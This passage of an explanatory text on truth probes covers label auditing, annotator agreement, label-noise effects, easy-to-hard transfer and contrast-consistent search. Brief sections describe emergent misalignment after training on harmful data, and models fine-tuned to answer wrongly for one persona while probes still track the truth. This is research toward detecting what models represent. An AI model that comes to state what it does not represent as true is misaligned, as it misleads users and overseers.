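A survey can record people's own beliefs separately from what they think others believe. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) asked about 23 people to rate each of 4,407 statements. They answered separately whether they agreed with the statement and whether they thought most other people would. Neither answer is a truth label, but comparing the answers with labels that someone has looked up would show where common belief differs from the truth.

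### When a language model writes the statement and its label

The second half of *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* studies emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly in general. Sturgeon and colleagues wanted to know whether such training also changes what the model represents as true, so they needed a different kind of statement.

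They used the language model Kimi K2.6 to write pairs of statements in twelve categories, including historical denial, conspiracy theories, crime, betrayal and kindness. For each category they requested 40 pairs six times, removed duplicates and very short statements, and kept 200 pairs, for a total of 2,400. The prompt defined the true member of a pair as "the factually correct / morally aligned / good stance" and the false member as its incorrect, misaligned or cynical counterpart.

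That definition combines at least two targets: factual claims, such as "Apollo astronauts landed on the moon in 1969", and moral claims, such as "You should keep promises to friends even when it is inconvenient". Some pairs contain both kinds. For example, "Donating resources to effective charities saves lives and reduces suffering" is paired with the false statement that donating "wastes money on ungrateful strangers", which is partly a claim about effects and partly an insult.

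Each statement got its label from its position in the pair, and nobody checked the labels separately. Sturgeon and colleagues then used a truth probe from each model to confirm the labels. The probes separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99.

This check does provide some evidence. The probes had apparently learned from Marks and Tegmark's statements, not from these pairs, so their scores would have been much lower if Kimi had often swapped the members of a pair. But the check is circular as a test of whether the labels record truth:

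1. The AUROC supports the labels only if the probe detects truth in statements about morality, crime and kindness.
2. The evidence that it does so is that its scores agree with the labels.

A probe that detected what a well-behaved assistant would approve of could agree just as well, because the prompt always asked for the approved statement in the "true" position. A probe can also separate statements cleanly when every label is wrong in the same way. The probe that distinguished beliefs of a past era from claims people rejected at the time was 95.2% accurate, although both groups were false.

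The mixture matters more for some of the study's results than for others. After training on bad medical advice, the probes' scores for false statements rose towards those for true ones, and scores for historical denial rose most in all three models. The labels for historical denial are reliable because the events are thoroughly documented. The second-largest rise was for statements praising people responsible for atrocities, but this could mean that the model came to approve of those people rather than to represent false claims as true.

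*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by separating the kinds of truth. It has about 1,200 statements each for definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth, and a separate set of 4,000 for ethics. Ambiguous examples were removed by hand. Researchers can therefore report how well a probe does on each kind. For the misalignment pairs, the simplest improvement would be to separate the factual claims from the moral ones and have people look up the factual ones without seeing Kimi's labels.

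### What a random audit can show

An audit means drawing claims at random, checking each one and counting the errors. If the share of wrong labels is p, the chance of finding none among n randomly chosen claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a check of 300 labels finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1% (the 95% upper confidence limit is 0.99%). It could still be 0.5%, which would mean 50 wrong labels in a dataset of 10,000 claims.

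The formula assumes that errors are independent. *VeRA* (2026) describes a method for generating new versions of maths problems. Experts checked 209 of the questions and found no errors, which puts the limit on the error rate at 1.4%. But versions of one problem share the program that calculates their answers, so a fault in the program would affect all of them. Counting each of the 149 groups of related questions once raises the limit to 2.0%. Truth datasets have the same structure when a statement and its negation depend on one lookup. If an audit finds no errors in 300 statements that form 150 such pairs, it supports a limit of 2% rather than 1%.

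Auditors can also disagree about what counts as an error. *PaperAnchor* (2026) studies numbers that AI agents add to scientific papers. Two language models checked a random sample of 300 of these numbers against the raw data. Both judged 13 to be wrong and disagreed about another 9, which puts the error rate between about 4% and 7%. Even the 4% figure is uncertain because the sample is small. Thirteen errors in 300 are compatible with a rate from about 2.5% to 7%.

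The auditors in that sample couldn't see the writing agent's explanation of where each number came from. In an earlier audit, the auditors could see it, and those who repeated the audit blind disagreed with 17 of the 40 errors it had reported. An audit of a truth dataset should therefore hide the existing label and any explanation from auditors until they have given an answer.

An audit's result also depends on what the annotators are asked to check. Annotators for *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how misleading context affects models, found a problem in only one of 150 items (0.67%). They checked whether each text followed the intended design but assumed that the underlying facts were correct. A dataset built from a faulty table could pass such an audit with no errors found.

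### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

When two people label the same claims, part of their agreement comes from chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected if each person assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. If both call half the claims true, they would agree on half by chance. With 90% observed agreement,

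κ = (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

A kappa of 1 means that two annotators agree perfectly, and 0 means that they agree no more often than expected by chance. When one label dominates, 90% agreement can correspond to a low kappa. For example, if both annotators label 95% of claims true, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of about −0.05.

The audit of *MisleadQA* is an extreme case of high agreement with low kappa. Two annotators judged each item, and they agreed on 149 of 150 (99.3%). If the judgements are treated as coming from the same two people, one passed every item and the other rejected only one, so chance agreement is also 99.3% and kappa is 0. There were too few faulty items to show whether the annotators could recognise one, so the low kappa doesn't mean they were careless. Mixing some known errors into an audit helps to test this.

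Kappa measures agreement between annotators, so it can be high even when their labels are wrong. Azaria and Mitchell's three judges all marked a statement about Lima's hours of sunshine as false, although it is true in winter.

### Checking a second source

Comparing labels with another reference work can reveal errors that annotators share. If two sources are each wrong on 2% of claims and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.04% of claims. If one copied from the other, both can be wrong on as many as 2%.

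PR-104 shows why sources need to be checked for independence. The drug's entry in the US National Cancer Institute's drug dictionary lists only "potential antitumor activity". The entry probably isn't an independent second source against the "true" label, because much of its description of how the drug works matches DrugBank's nearly word for word. This suggests that one copied the other or both copied the same text. The trial results would be better evidence, because they come from the people who tested the drug.

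### Finding suspect labels automatically

A random audit estimates how many labels are wrong but finds only those in the sample. Confident learning searches the whole dataset for likely errors:

1. Divide the dataset into parts. Train a classifier on all but one part and have it predict the labels of the part left out, then repeat until every claim has a prediction.
2. For each label, average the probability that the classifier gives to that label on the claims that carry it. This average becomes the label's threshold.
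3. Flag a claim if its probability for a different label reaches that label's threshold.

Suppose the classifier gives an average probability of 0.80 for "false" on claims labelled false. If it gives 0.92 for "false" on a claim labelled true, the method flags that claim.

Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They estimated that, across the sets, an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. Human reviewers confirmed about half of the flagged errors they checked. If the other half are false alarms, automatically correcting every flagged label would introduce new errors.

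A simpler method is to look for questions that nearly every model gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. A manual check found two wrong answer keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of one high school exam and none in two other exams. The other flagged questions were hard, relied on images or referred to other questions.

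The search can also miss errors, so the items it does not flag need an audit. For *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long real conversations, a model that had no part in building the data checked all 1,533 items. Its first instructions misdescribed part of the data and had to be replaced. People then checked its findings against the source, and the audit led to corrections in 178 items and the removal of 67. They also read 119 items that the model had not flagged and found no faulty answers, which puts its miss rate below about 2.5%.

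An automatic search for label errors can miss wrong labels in a truth dataset if its classifier has learned popular belief, because the classifier won't flag errors that match that belief. It may instead flag correct labels on misconceptions, which are the claims that separate truth from belief. Deleting every flagged claim could therefore leave a dataset that looks cleaner but no longer distinguishes the two. A person should look up each flagged claim before changing the dataset.

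### Error rates in MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam

Published audits have found many wrong answers even in heavily used tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 school, university and professional subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) rechecked a sample of its questions by hand and estimated that 6.49% of the test's questions contain an error, such as an incorrect answer marked as correct, an unclear question or more than one correct option. Errors were concentrated in a few subjects, and 57% of the virology questions checked had one. The team released its corrections as MMLU-Redux, which eventually covered 5,700 questions.

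Errors at that rate matter little when models score 40%. But *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that models now exceed 90% on MMLU, so faulty questions could account for much of the apparent gap between their scores and 100%.

That paper introduces Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a much harder test by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Its makers paid people to report errors. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), they removed every correctly reported error, along with questions that a web search could easily answer, and settled on 2,500 questions in April 2025. They replaced some deleted questions from a backup pool, as Scale Labs notes, and models scored about the same as before.

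In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) (*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*). It used an AI agent to search the literature and had experts check a sample of the agent's findings. HLE's makers later had experts review questions in biology, chemistry and health, and reported disagreement on about 18%. The two figures differ partly because experts can disagree with an answer for reasons other than a clear error.

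Labels for hard questions are especially prone to error because few people can check them. A truth dataset of city locations avoids this problem, but one with enough obscure claims to test a strong model may not.

### How random errors change a score

Suppose a probe classifies a share a of claims correctly and a share e of the test labels is wrong at random. The probe's output matches the label in two cases: when both are right, which happens for a(1 − e) of the claims, and when both are wrong, which happens for (1 − a)e. With only two possible labels, two wrong answers always match. So

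observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

For a probe with 95% accuracy and 5% label errors, this gives

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

The probe appears to be 90.5% accurate. A perfect probe would appear to be 95% accurate.

If an audit has estimated e, the formula can be turned round to recover the real accuracy:

a = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

If a probe's measured accuracy is 0.905 and the label error rate e is 5%, its corrected accuracy is 0.95. If the audit had estimated e at 2% instead, the corrected accuracy would be 0.92, so the correction depends on the audit's accuracy. Random label errors also shrink the difference between two probes by a factor of 1 − 2e. With 5% errors, a real gap of 2 points appears as 1.8. The better probe still scores higher, provided the test set is large enough.

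AUROC follows the same formula if claims labelled true and claims labelled false contain equal shares of errors. A perfect probe would therefore score 0.96 if 4% of the labels were random errors. An AUROC of 0.96 on the misalignment pairs is compatible with 96 swapped pairs out of 2,400.

Random errors in the training labels do less harm than one might expect. In a large set where a share e of each group is mislabelled at random, the average activation of the "true" group becomes (1 − e)μ⁺ + eμ⁻, and that of the "false" group becomes (1 − e)μ⁻ + eμ⁺. The mean-difference probe then finds

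w = (1 − 2e)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

The resulting vector is shorter but points in the same direction, so the ranking of claims doesn't change. In a small training set, the few label errors may not average out and can change the vector's direction, as one wrong label about Cairo did in the example probe.

### How systematic errors change the ranking

Wrong labels have a different effect when they follow a pattern. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 claims, 50 of which are popular misconceptions. Truth and popular belief agree on the other 950. The table compares a perfect truth probe with a perfect popular-belief probe under three sets of labels.

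| Labels | Truth probe | Popular-belief probe |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 correct | 100% | 95% |
| 50 wrong at random | 95% | 90.5% on average |
| 50 wrong, all following popular belief | 95% | 100% |

The last two sets have the same error rate, and the truth probe scores 95% on both. But it outscores the popular-belief probe only when the errors are random. When they are systematic, the popular-belief probe scores higher, so a researcher who picks the probe with the higher score will pick the wrong one.

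Correcting the scores for a 5% error rate doesn't help. For the popular-belief probe, the formula gives (1 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.10), or about 106%. A result above 100% suggests that the errors aren't random, but a less accurate belief probe would have a corrected score of 100% or less, which wouldn't reveal the problem.

Systematic errors also affect training more than random ones. If the 50 misconceptions are in the "true" group, they shift the group's average activation towards whatever feature marks popular claims, and collecting more claims with the same problem doesn't remove the shift. The audit report should therefore list the individual errors as well as their number. Five wrong labels on unrelated claims are less worrying than five that all mark an experimental drug as approved.

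### Testing for clues in the wording

Even when every label is correct, the labels can match a pattern unrelated to truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, October 2026) tests for one kind of pattern by training several kinds of classifier to predict the label from a statement's wording alone. Their inputs are counts of the statement's single words, pairs of neighbouring words and runs of two to four characters. The classifier that does best on a validation set gives the baseline, which Garg calls the floor.

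On most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, wording gives little away. All the sets are balanced, so guessing gives about 0.50.

| Statements | Accuracy from wording alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.46 | 0.40–0.52 |
| Negated cities | 0.45 | 0.39–0.50 |
| Spanish translations | 0.65 | 0.52–0.76 |
| Negated translations | 0.49 | 0.38–0.62 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.99 | 0.97–1.00 |
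| "x is smaller than y" | 0.97 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Two city claims joined by "and" | 0.56 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Two city claims joined by "or" | 0.53 | 0.48–0.59 |
| Companies | 0.53 | 0.46–0.59 |
| CommonClaim | 0.62 | 0.59–0.65 |
| CounterFact, a set of factual statements | 0.53 | 0.52–0.54 |

The low figure for cities suggests that matching how often each country appears in true and false statements worked. CommonClaim's 0.62 means its true and false statements differ somewhat in style. Wording could explain part of a probe's 0.80 score on CommonClaim, but not all of it.

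To compare a probe with the baseline, Garg calculates how much of the remaining room for improvement the probe achieves:

U = (probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

For the transfer from number comparisons to translations, U is (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) = 0.94. Training on plain and negated statements about cities and testing on negated translations gave a similar result. Wording alone scored 0.50, while the probes scored 0.96 on Llama-2-13B and 0.99 on Llama-2-70B.

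Two other transfers are less reassuring. The wording classifier scored 0.35 when trained on plain city statements and tested on negated ones, because it had memorised pairs of cities and countries whose labels are reversed in the negated set. The probes scored 0.75 on the 13B model but 0.37 on the 70B model. The wording classifier scored 0 when trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones, since a number that makes a "larger than" statement true usually makes a "smaller than" statement false. The 13B probe scored only 0.07 on this transfer, so it may have relied on the same clue.

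A low floor rules out only clues that a simple classifier can learn from the training statements. A probe could still be detecting popular belief or likely text, because recognising those takes knowledge that isn't in the word counts. The test takes little compute and needs only the statements, labels and data split. It would be a sensible check on the misalignment pairs, where the false statements often include phrases such as "a smart way" or "merely virtue signaling".

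### What to record for each claim

Tracing an error requires more than a statement and a label. *TruthEval* (2024), a set of 885 statements ranging from facts to conspiracy theories, records a category, a sub-category and a source for each. The Hugging Face dataset *truthfulness legacy* has separate columns for the label, an explanation, a common-knowledge label and the claim's source dataset. Separating the two labels is a good idea, but the explanation and the common-knowledge label can be blank for claims taken from TruthfulQA, such as those about swallowing watermelon seeds.

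A fuller record for the PR-104 claim might look like this:

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| *Exact wording* | PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors |
| *Kind of claim and target* | Factual; truth in the world |
| *Label* | False, if "indicated" means approved for use |
| *Source* | DrugBank's indication field, with the database version and the original sentence |
| *How the statement was made* | A template filled in by programs that find disease names |
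| *Related claims* | Its negation, which depends on the same lookup |
| *Checks* | Each checker's answer, and whether they had seen the label |
| *Second source* | National Cancer Institute; shares text with DrugBank, so not independent |
| *Dates* | When the source was last checked and when the accepted answer last changed |
| *Corrections* | "True" in the published dataset, with the date of and reason for the change |

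If a language model wrote the claim, the record should include the model's name and the prompt. Readers of the misalignment pairs can see that "true" includes "morally aligned" only because Sturgeon and colleagues published their prompt. Labels for what a particular model holds to be true belong in a separate column.

Corrections should be released as a new version of the dataset, with the old one still available. *MisleadQA* kept its one faulty item in the released version so that the dataset would still match the recorded model responses. That is reasonable as long as the item's record mentions the fault, because anyone who reuses the dataset can then exclude the item.

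## Applying a probe trained on settled claims to open ones

The claims people most want to check with a truth probe are often ones nobody can label yet, such as "Volcanic eruptions helped kill off the dinosaurs". Researchers try to get around this with easy-to-hard transfer, which means training a probe on claims people can check, such as "Paris is in France", and then applying it to claims they can't. They hope that the model has inferred more from its training text than appears in its answers, and that the probe can recover this information.

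### What has to hold

A probe's score on the volcano claim is informative only under three conditions:

1. The model has a view on the claim. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that the model must be able to evaluate a claim and must also do so while reading it. A model that could weigh the evidence over several pages of reasoning might not do so when it reads one sentence.
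2. The model represents this view as it represents plain facts, along the same direction and at the layer the probe reads.
3. No other feature of the claim affects the score more than the model's view does.

Good results on settled claims can't establish the third condition, because a feature that varies a lot among open claims may hardly vary among settled ones. In an invented example, a model's activation has one number for truth, which is 1 for true claims and −1 for false ones, and another for political leaning, which is close to 0 for every claim about cities. Chance differences in the training data give the probe w = (2, 0.5) and b = 0, and it classifies cities perfectly. But among claims about economic policy, the number for political leaning runs from −8 to 8. The probe misclassifies a true claim at −8, which scores 2×1 + 0.5×(−8) = −2, and a false claim at 8, which scores 2×(−1)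 + 0.5×8 = 2.

Even if all three conditions hold, the model's view may be wrong. Settled claims also don't show whether a probe measures truth, expert consensus or the model's stance, so the meaning of its score on an open claim is uncertain.

### Models fine-tuned to answer wrongly

To test transfer, researchers need questions whose answers they know but can treat as unknown during training. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built such a test with eight models of up to 12 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models. Each of these answers correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a particular kind of mistake if it contains "Bob". For example, when asked whether a city is the capital of its region, the model bases its answer for Bob on whether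 the city is the region's largest.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They measured success by the share of a performance gap that a probe recovers:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers in Bob's prompts. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between them, so its output mostly tracked the correct answer even when the model gave a different one.

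They then made the test harder by training only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and testing on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The harder addition questions, for instance, used larger numbers. The best probe's AUROC was 0.79, which recovered about 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. The same probe recovered 92% of the gap on whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, but only 40% on a set of science questions, which are closer to what people would want to check.

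The outputs of probes in the middle layers tended to match the correct answer, while those of probes in later layers sometimes matched Bob's mistakes. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did almost as well as at its best layer, measured on questions like those it was trained on. Researchers could apply this rule to open claims because it needs no labels for the hard questions.

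They also built a detector for cases where the model's answers no longer tracked the truth. It learns the usual pattern of the probes' scores across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measures how far a new question's scores are from that pattern. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. A similar detector might flag open claims that are unlike anything in the probe's training set, although it might also flag every open claim.

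These results are good evidence that a probe can still track the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. They are weaker evidence about open claims, because fine-tuning had taught the models to answer correctly for Alice, which largely guaranteed the first condition, that the model has a view. A model can't be trained this way on the volcanoes, because nobody knows the right answer.

### From simple statements to exam questions

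Bao and colleagues tested transfer on Llama-3.1-8B without first teaching it the answers. They trained probes on simple statements about six topics, such as cities and animals, and applied them to exam questions from MMLU and trivia questions from TriviaQA. On MMLU, these probes were generally better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than probes trained on MMLU questions. Adding three wrong example answers to the prompt made almost no difference.

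They also used a probe to filter the model's own answers. The model answered each trivia question 20 times, and 55.29% of its answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.26% of the answers, of which 64.06% were correct. It therefore kept about 93% of the correct answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones. The filter is useful, but more than a third of the answers it accepted were still wrong.

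Transfer also depends on the variety of the training claims. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone. It was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Asking the model whether an answer was correct was more accurate on those datasets, at 63%.

Liu and colleagues raised accuracy on kinds of task absent from the training data to about 70% by training on more than 40 datasets. The number of examples mattered much less than the number of datasets, and even ten examples from each worked well. Someone with a limited labelling budget should therefore label a few claims of many kinds rather than thousands about cities. But 70% is far below the near-perfect scores that probes reach on claims about cities, and all these test questions had known answers.

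### Longer reasoning and unfamiliar wording

Judging an open scientific claim usually takes more steps of reasoning than judging a claim about a city's location. Poulis and colleagues varied the number of steps while keeping the subject the same. Each statement in one set lists two cities and gives the number that are in a certain country. Statements in another set do the same with five cities. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on the two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists.

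The model's activations therefore contained a lot of information about the right answer, and the two-city probe missed most of it. The second condition failed because the model represented the answer differently from the easier ones. Similarly, in arithmetic, probes trained on two-step calculations scored below 0.65 on three-step ones. The harder statements are also longer, so length may explain part of the drop. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with up to about 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

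The prompt also affects how well a probe transfers. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before simple city statements, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without it. But the question also improved some kinds of transfer. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic averaged 0.96 on simple city statements, negations and pairs when the question was included, but transferred poorly without it, possibly because the question makes the model evaluate the statement instead of just processing it. Researchers should therefore use the same prompt for settled and open claims.

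Unfamiliar wording is a separate problem because it can make probes worse at distinguishing true statements from false ones. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tested probes on statements rewritten with typos, extra punctuation or unusual word order, or translated into French and Spanish. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, but the scores fell as the text became less probable under the model.

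The researchers summarised each decline as a slope, which would be 0 if the AUROC stayed the same. The slope was −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.64 when they prompted the model for a judgement instead. Across models, the slope for a non-linear probe ranged from −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, was therefore the least robust, although it did well when Bao and colleagues tested negation.

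The researchers trained and tested these probes on the same kind of altered text, so the decline means that true and false statements had become harder to separate in the activations, not that the probes failed to transfer from normal wording. Heavy typos might explain some of this by making statements unreadable, but translated statements stay readable, and translation lowered the scores more than its effect on text probability would suggest. Open claims seldom contain many typos, but they often use new technical terms and unusual phrasing, so a dataset should include settled claims written in the same style.

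### Contrast-consistent search

Another approach is to train on the open claims themselves, without labels. Burns and colleagues designed contrast-consistent search for this purpose. It works in four steps:

1. Write each question with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and save the model's activation for each version.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. This removes most of the difference that the words themselves make.
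3. Fit a linear probe that turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, written p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.
4. Choose the probe that minimises the average of this loss over all questions:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is small if the probabilities the probe gives a claim and its negation add up to about 1, as they should. The second is small if one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

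| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

On ten datasets and five models that are now very old, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%.

The method still needs labels in two places. The top two rows of the table have the same loss although they give opposite answers, so training can't determine whether a high number means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues calculated the test accuracy both ways and reported the higher one. They also sketched a way to choose the sign without labels, using statements joined by "and". Mallen and colleagues chose it using labelled validation questions. Choosing the sign on the test set can make a useless probe look good.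 For example, a probe with random weights and an AUROC of 0.3 scores 0.7 when its sign is flipped.

Researchers also need labels to measure the probe's accuracy. They could use settled claims for this and to fix the sign, but that works only if the probe detects the same feature in settled and open claims.

A probe trained with this loss might not track truth, because many other features also fit the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can give zero loss. Let h be 1 for questions that have the feature and 0 for the rest, and let p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term is then [h − h]² = 0, and the second is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. The proof shows that such probes can exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them.

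Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which features contrast-consistent search finds. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and randomly added the word "Banana" to half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Contrast-consistent search did no better than chance at classifying the reviews, and many of its runs sorted the prompts by the added word with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, each prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They may have been tracking a simulated belief, or just whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer. Probes trained with labels worked well in both versions, so even easy labels help exclude such features.

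The main attraction of contrast-consistent search is that it can be trained on hard questions without labels, but Mallen and colleagues also found that doing so made its results worse. It recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when they trained it on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when they trained it on all the questions, including the hard ones.

### When another feature is stronger than truth

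In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on data meant to resemble claims people can't label. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their methods included contrast-consistent search, several ways of prompting, combinations of many probes and an easy-to-hard probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" statements.

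In one experiment, Canavan and colleagues gave the model a school maths problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and each method had to pick the correct one. They then added a sentence in which a professor agreed with one of the two answers, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of verb tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement is more prominent to the model than punctuation or tense.

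Another experiment used political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. Every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels when the prompt asked for political leaning, and nearly all still did when it asked for factual correctness. The only exceptions were combinations of probes built from the main directions in which the activations vary, and these made the same kind of error on a set of online comments.

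This is the same failure as in the invented example about economic policy, but with real statements. It is a serious problem for probing contested claims, many of which have a political side. A high score for a claim about the minimum wage might show only that the claim sounds left-wing.

Canavan and colleagues also tested whether the methods recognise questions that have no factual answer. They mixed maths solutions with value statements, such as opinions on how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores and value statements scores in between. They measured this as

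relative confidence = ½Var(M) / [½Var(M) + ½Var(V) + ¼(μ_M − μ_V)²]

where Var is the variance of the scores, μ is their average, and M and V stand for maths and value statements. If the two groups have the same average and the same spread, the result is 50%. If value statements have the same average but only a quarter of the variance, it is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 80%.

Every method scored below 60%, including some with AUROCs above 0.8 on the maths. Methods that ranked maths solutions well were therefore about as confident about political values as about arithmetic. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account, also reports that one prompting method marked every politically liberal answer as correct. Some of the low scores have a different cause, because a method that merely separates maths from politics makes the averages differ and also lowers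 the result. A comparison probe trained on correct maths labels, with the value statements labelled 0.5, did well, which is a reason to include such claims in the training set instead of dropping them.

The easy-to-hard probe did better in a test of unbalanced data. The task was to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones, using training sets in which 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the easy-to-hard probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, while no other method exceeded 0.75. With the smaller model, it reached only 0.67. The balance of the unlabelled sequences can't affect this probe because it never uses them. This would also be an advantage with open claims, since nobody knows what share of them is true.

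These experiments may understate how well easy-to-hard transfer can work. Garg's classifiers, which use only wording, get 99% of the "larger than" statements right, so a probe trained on those statements may learn little about truth. In a preliminary test on the maths problems, Canavan and colleagues added more of Marks and Tegmark's datasets and got similar results. But Liu and colleagues needed dozens of varied datasets to get reasonable transfer, and nobody appears to have run the PolitiFact test on a probe trained that broadly. Canavan and colleagues also acknowledge that the mixture of maths and politics is artificial.

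Researchers could find these failures because they had labels for the test questions. Open claims have no such labels, so a probe could track political leaning instead of truth for years without anyone noticing.

### Checking scores against later answers

One way to test a probe on open claims is to record its scores and wait for the answers. The following is a design, not a completed experiment:

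1. Choose a model with a known training cutoff and keep a copy of it.
2. List open claims that someone will probably settle, such as whether a drug in a current trial works better than a placebo. Write down what result would count as an answer, and pair each claim with its negation.
3. Train the probe on settled claims. Fix the layer, prompt, sign and boundary before applying it to any open claim.
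4. Record the scores and the date, together with the model's own answers and a survey of experts.
5. When the results arrive, have people who haven't seen the scores assign the labels.

Researchers can avoid the wait by using an older model and claims that people have settled since its training cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues labelled changes of office holder in much this way, so collecting later answers is practical. For science, the most useful claims are those on which the experts turned out to be wrong. One is the claim that 3-SAT needs exponential time, which many researchers relied on until its refutation in October 2026. In a model trained before then, a probe that follows expert opinion should give this claim a high score, and so should a probe that reads the model's stance, if the model had adopted the experts' view. A low score would be more interesting, but a result from one claim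 is only weak evidence.

Leaked hints could inflate the results. A trial's outcome may appear in a press release or conference abstract months before the journal article, and developers may fine-tune a model on text from after its stated cutoff. If researchers write the claims after learning the answers, their wording can also give the answers away. Researchers could reduce leakage by taking the wording from documents written before the result, such as trial registrations, and by leaving out claims settled soon after the cutoff.

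Another difficulty is that testing the probe takes many claims. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 14 of 20 claims right about 6% of the time, so a probe with that score may be no better than chance. Comparing the probe with experts takes far more data. If the probe's true accuracy is 70% and that of the majority of experts is 65%, with independent errors, researchers would need about 1,400 claims for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Several claims that depend on the same trial should count as roughly one.

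The overall score can also mislead, because a probe that only matches expert opinion will be right whenever the experts are. Researchers should therefore report separate scores for claims the experts got wrong, and for claims that turned out true and those that turned out false. True claims may be overrepresented, since a proof or a clear trial result can settle that something is so, while the absence of an effect often stays in doubt. This would raise the overall score of a probe that leans towards "true".

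Finally, claims that people settle within a few years differ from those that stay open. A drug trial has a fixed question, a planned end date and a result that most doctors will accept. The dispute about the dinosaurs has none of these and may depend on how geologists weigh several kinds of incomplete evidence. Success on drug trials would be a good reason to use the probe on other drug trials, but only a weak reason to trust its score on the volcano claim.
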